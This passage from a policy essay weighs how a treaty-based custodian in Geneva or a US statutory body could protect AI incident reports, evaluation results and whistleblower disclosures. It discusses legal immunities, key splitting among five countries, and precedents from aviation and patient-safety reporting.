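The proposal's whistleblower programme is its most useful part for a custodian. Developers would regularly send relevant employees to a nearby building that the inspecting side had secured. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so nobody could tell who had reported something. OpenAI publicly listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, so a yearly visit from each person on a project of that size seems feasible. Under the draft superintelligence treaty, by contrast, a researcher's home state may oversee her interview, which would make it hard for her to reveal anything her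 government wanted to hide.

### Who could compel the proposed bodies

Belfield's plan for the agency does not mention immunity or testimony. The first eleven articles of the draft superintelligence treaty set up the technical body and its secrecy rules, but they give the body no immunity from legal process and its staff no right to refuse to testify. Baker and colleagues discuss how to protect whistleblowers from surveillance and retaliation, but their sections on whistleblowers and stored data do not cover court orders against the people who receive the reports.

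This omission may only mean that immunities were left for later. States often put an organisation's immunities in a separate agreement, as the IAEA's members did in 1959, two years after founding it. But the omission matters more for a body that takes employees' disclosures than for one that counts chips, because exposing an employee's name cannot be undone, whereas a state can replace a lost inventory.

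*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests giving inspectors international warrants to search properties, files and computers, perhaps with the approval of an international judge whom the host country had accepted. A custodian could use a similar judge to protect its deposits from compelled disclosure. A state that wanted access to a deposit would have to persuade a judge it had helped to choose, rather than its own courts.

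Technology cannot yet replace these legal rules. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that proposals such as Belfield's depend on tools that are not ready for governments to use, including ways to verify a claim about an AI system without seeing private data. Until such tools work, people will have to read sensitive files, and courts or spies can seek the information from them.

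### One custodian for three deposits

A workable custodian would treat incident reports, evaluation results and employees' disclosures differently, because they expose different people to different harms. In the design below, a group of states founds the custodian by treaty. The founders could include some of the 21 states that, as Stanciuc reported, called for an international body. The treaty makes everything the custodian holds inviolable and bars members' courts from questioning its present or former staff about deposits. Switzerland confirms these protections in a headquarters agreement.

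| Deposit | Legal protection | Place | What the custodian keeps | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report | Inviolable archive | Geneva | A one-page coded record and a hash of the full report | All member states read the record, and analysts examine the report at the developer's office |
| Evaluation result | Inviolable archive and a qualified privilege for the analysis | Offline in Geneva, with an encrypted backup in Luxembourg | Its own analysis, but no models or transcripts | Five named analysts, while the developer gets repair advice and governments get alerts |
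| Employee's disclosure | Absolute privilege in civil and regulatory cases, and private review by a judge in criminal ones | Geneva only | A rewritten summary without her name | Two intake officers hear her, and analysts read the summary |

The tests below assume that the developer is in San Francisco and that the United States has not joined the treaty. The United States is more likely to stay out than to join because the White House is hostile to global AI governance.

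### The incident report

The coded record would hold only basic facts, such as the date and severity. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends this style for standard reports on AI security incidents. The record would avoid narrative text and use categories broad enough to each cover a fair number of reports, so that an entry reveals less about its source. The developer would probably not need an export licence to send the record.

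The FTC could still get the original from the developer, so it would not need an order against the custodian. The design protects the report from the custodian's other members but not from the US government, and the custodian should tell developers this before they sign. An analyst who flew to San Francisco to read the report might also receive a subpoena while there.

The custodian could use the hash to show that the developer had altered the report before giving it to the FTC, but not to recover a report the developer had destroyed. For an incident that killed people, the treaty might require the developer to deposit a complete encrypted copy, despite the extra risk of theft.

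American sanctions on the custodian would stop the developer from sending new records and from admitting analysts. The members could still read the old records and add incidents from other countries. But their information would be out of date within months, and it would leave out the companies with some of the most capable models.

A hacker who broke in would find the coded records, which dozens of officials could already read. The weakness is that there are few developers, so an entry about a severe hacking incident in August could fit only a few companies, and a competitor might guess which one. Broader categories would hide the developer better but make the record less useful to other governments, so some loss of anonymity seems unavoidable.

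### The evaluation result

Suppose a private evaluator finds that a model can break into hospital networks and writes up how it got this result. The transcripts would stay in a secure room at the developer, where the custodian's analysts would examine them. The analysts would take away only their own conclusions and compare these with results from other developers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) supports such secure arrangements because they allow closer scrutiny with little loss of security. It also reports a gap between what is technically possible and what developers have built.

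*AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that systems for sharing such information have enforceable handling rules, several levels of access, and limits on use. In this design, only the five analysts would see the full comparison. Governments that received an alert would promise to use it only to reduce the danger. If a government used an alert to prosecute a developer, the custodian could do little except stop sending that government alerts.

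The evaluator is the easiest party for an American court to reach. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests contracts that require evaluators to warn the developer of a demand for information, unless the law forbids it, and to ask the court for a protective order. The warning gives the developer time to object. The order can limit who sees a document and keep it out of the public record, but the agency that made the demand may still get it.

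The custodian's comparison would be safer, as long as the five analysts stayed out of reach of American courts. The custodian therefore could not hire Americans for this work unless the United States joined the treaty and Congress wrote a privilege into law. The FTC could still demand the developer's copy of the repair advice.

Sanctions would cut off new American results here too, and they could prevent the custodian from paying for its building and software. An offline archive would survive this if the custodian had cash and spare machines.

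Encryption would keep someone who stole the backup in Luxembourg from reading it, but it can't stop a spy among the five analysts from remembering the comparison. Requiring two people to be present whenever the file is open would at least limit copying. The custodian also has to decide who keeps the key.

### Splitting the key among five countries

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a key so that, for example, any three of five people can restore it. The key is the number at which a parabola crosses the vertical axis of a graph. Each person receives one other point on the curve. Three points are enough to draw the parabola and read off the key, but infinitely many parabolas pass through any two points. Real systems use a form of arithmetic in which two shares reveal nothing about the key.

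Suppose holders in five countries each have one share. The numbers here are illustrative and do not estimate any real country's behaviour. If each holder has a probability *p* of having to surrender its share, and the five cases are independent, the probability that at least three surrender is

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵.

With *p* = 20%, the three terms are 5.12%, 0.64% and 0.03%. The chance of disclosure is therefore about 5.8%, compared with 20% if one holder has the whole key.

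The same formula gives the risk that the custodian loses access to its own archive, because that happens when at least three shares are missing. If each holder has a 10% chance of losing its share, for instance through a fire or a coup, the archive has a 0.9% chance of becoming unreadable, compared with 10% if there were a single holder.

Other thresholds improve one result at the expense of the other.

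| Arrangement (illustrative) | Chance of forced disclosure | Chance of losing access |
|---|---|---|
| One holder with the whole key | 20% | 10% |
| Any two of five shares | 26.3% | 0.05% |
| Any three of five shares | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| Any four of five shares | 0.7% | 8.1% |

Requiring only two shares makes disclosure more likely than with one holder, because a government can try five holders and needs to succeed with only two. Requiring four protects secrecy much better but makes accidents almost as dangerous as with one holder. Three seems a sensible choice for the comparison of developers, which would be harmful to leak and hard to replace.

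The improvement in secrecy depends on the holders giving way independently, which is hard to guarantee. The United States, for example, could threaten all five countries with tariffs on the same day. Suppose each holder still has a 20% chance of giving way, but half of that chance comes from a single campaign that breaks all five. The campaign then has a 10% chance of succeeding. If it doesn't succeed, each holder has about an 11% chance of giving way independently, and the chance that at least three do is 1.2%. The total chance of disclosure is 10% + 90% × 1.2%, or about 11%. If the whole 20% comes from the campaign, the chance of disclosure is 20% again, and splitting the key has not improved secrecy.

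Under strong pressure, a split among five holders can be less safe than relying on one. If pressure raised each holder's chance of giving way to 60%, and the holders still decided independently, the chance that at least three would give way would be 68%. The split also puts the custodian's own access at risk, since sanctions that stopped three holders from dealing with it would lock it out of its archive.

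The choice of countries therefore matters more than their number. Five European foundations that all depended on dollar payments would add little protection against US pressure. Holders in Switzerland, Singapore, Brazil, South Africa and Norway would be harder to pressure all at once, though each country still trades with both the United States and China. The treaty could also require every holder to wait 30 days before releasing a share, except for an emergency alert, and to tell the other four about any threat. These measures would prevent a secret disclosure, though they would not stop a determined great power from getting the information.

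### The employee's disclosure

If an engineer reports a hidden test result, the custodian can best protect her by not keeping her name. An intake officer would check that she works for the developer, hear her account, and summarize it in different words. Within three days, he would destroy any record of her name and give her a random code. She could use the code to return, add information, or read messages from the custodian.

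As a result, the custodian could not telephone her with an urgent question or confirm her story if the developer fired her for talking. It could give her a signed receipt proving that she had made a report, but the receipt would be dangerous if her employer found it. The officers would also have to destroy names as a fixed routine, because destroying one after a court had asked for it could be a crime.

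A court order to the custodian would not reveal the engineer's name. The two officers might remember her face, but they would live in Switzerland, and the treaty would bar members' courts from questioning them. The engineer would still have to answer the FTC's questions unless an American law let her refuse. If a criminal defendant needed her evidence, a judge could read the summary in private but could not summon her. The custodian could leave a message under her code asking her to come forward, but she might ignore it.

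Someone watching the developer's network or the custodian's door could identify an engineer who contacted the custodian, without a court order. The routine visits that Baker and colleagues propose would solve this if every relevant engineer made one. But the developer would have to agree, and the custodian would need an office near San Francisco. If the United States stayed outside the treaty, it would have no duty to respect that office's immunity. Without the visits, the custodian could only advise the engineer to call from her own phone, away from work.

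Sanctions would do the most damage here, because they would apply to the engineer herself. A company can have its lawyers apply for a licence to deal with a sanctioned body, but an engineer acting alone would probably stay silent.

An intruder would find a summary without the source's name, but the developer might still be able to identify her from it if only six people had seen the test. The officers could leave out dates and technical details, and wait until more people knew of the result before issuing a warning. In a small team even these precautions would sometimes fail, so the custodian should tell the source about the risk before she starts.

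### A domestic custodian protected by statute

Congress could protect an American custodian directly, drawing on two existing American schemes that limit how people's reports of mistakes can be used against them.

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner crashed into a Virginia mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess errors to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over the reports in 1976.

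Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew now send NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System about 100,000 reports a year. NASA's analysts can telephone a reporter with questions before they remove the identifying details and return the part of the form with the reporter's name, stamped as proof of filing. NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. FAA rules bar the agency from using the reports for enforcement, except for accidents and crimes, which the programme does not cover. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually also avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of it from someone else.

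These protections rest largely on FAA regulations and policy, so the agency could weaken them without a new Act of Congress. They have still lasted for half a century, probably because the FAA benefits from the reports. *Beyond Training* (2026) draws on aviation to recommend that AI reporting be kept separate from liability and that the operator, the regulator and the investigator have different roles, because otherwise operators suppress reports or regulators politicise them. Anonymity would be harder to protect in AI, since only a few dozen people could have written a report about an unreleased model, compared with thousands for a report about a jet engine.

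The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 gives stronger protection against courts. Hospitals and doctors can send analyses of medical errors to private patient safety organisations that the federal health department has listed. The Act makes this material privileged, so nobody can normally obtain it through a civil, criminal or administrative subpoena or use it as evidence. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses identifiable material can be fined. Hospitals may not punish employees for reporting to such an organisation in good faith.

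The Act does not cover a patient's original medical record, so an injured patient can still learn what happened. In a criminal case, a judge can also release protected material after reading it in private, if it contains evidence of a crime, is important to the case, and is not reasonably available elsewhere. Both rules would suit an AI custodian, because developers could not hide their original logs by depositing them, and the custodian would not have to invent its own procedure for criminal courts.

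Some state courts have read the privilege narrowly. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), Florida's Supreme Court held that the privilege did not cover incident reports that state law required the hospital to make, even though the hospital had placed them in its patient safety system. An AI statute modelled on the Act could have the same gap. Since October 2026 the White House has wanted developers to report incidents immediately, so a court might find that the most important reports were never privileged.

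Congress could write a similar law for AI evaluators. METR, for example, could register as an AI safety organisation, and the FTC could then demand a developer's logs but not METR's analysis or an engineer's confidential account. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a different incentive, a safe harbour that would reduce or remove penalties for companies that find violations through audits, disclose them promptly and correct them, except in serious or bad-faith cases. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends a reporting system run by the government, which could keep reports confidential to protect companies' proprietary information. That would protect companies from competitors, but it would not protect an engineer who feared officials seeing the report.

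A domestic statute would protect the engineer better than the Geneva design in most situations. It would bind the FTC and the federal courts, while the treaty would bind them only if the United States joined. It could let her refuse to say whom she had told, and punish her employer for retaliating. Showing the evidence to American analysts in the United States would not count as an export, and the custodian could hire the best of them. The government could still try to close the custodian by removing it from the register, but would be less likely to make talking to the custodian a crime.

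The Geneva custodian would be the better choice if the engineer distrusted the US government. Congress can repeal a privilege, and officials willing to break the law can search an office in San Francisco more easily than one in Switzerland. A foreign custodian could also collect failure reports from developers in Europe and Asia that would never send them to an American body. It could warn other countries about an American model even if the US government preferred to keep quiet. Neither custodian has a clear advantage against hackers, though the domestic one could get help from American security agencies if it was willing to give them some access to its files.

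The two could also work together. The 2005 Act lets patient safety organisations send non-identifying data to a national network of databases used to find patterns across hospitals. Protected custodians in the United States, Britain and Japan could similarly send coded incident records to Geneva and keep names and technical details at home. China could take part through its own body, but other countries would have no good way to tell whether that body was leaving out the worst incidents.
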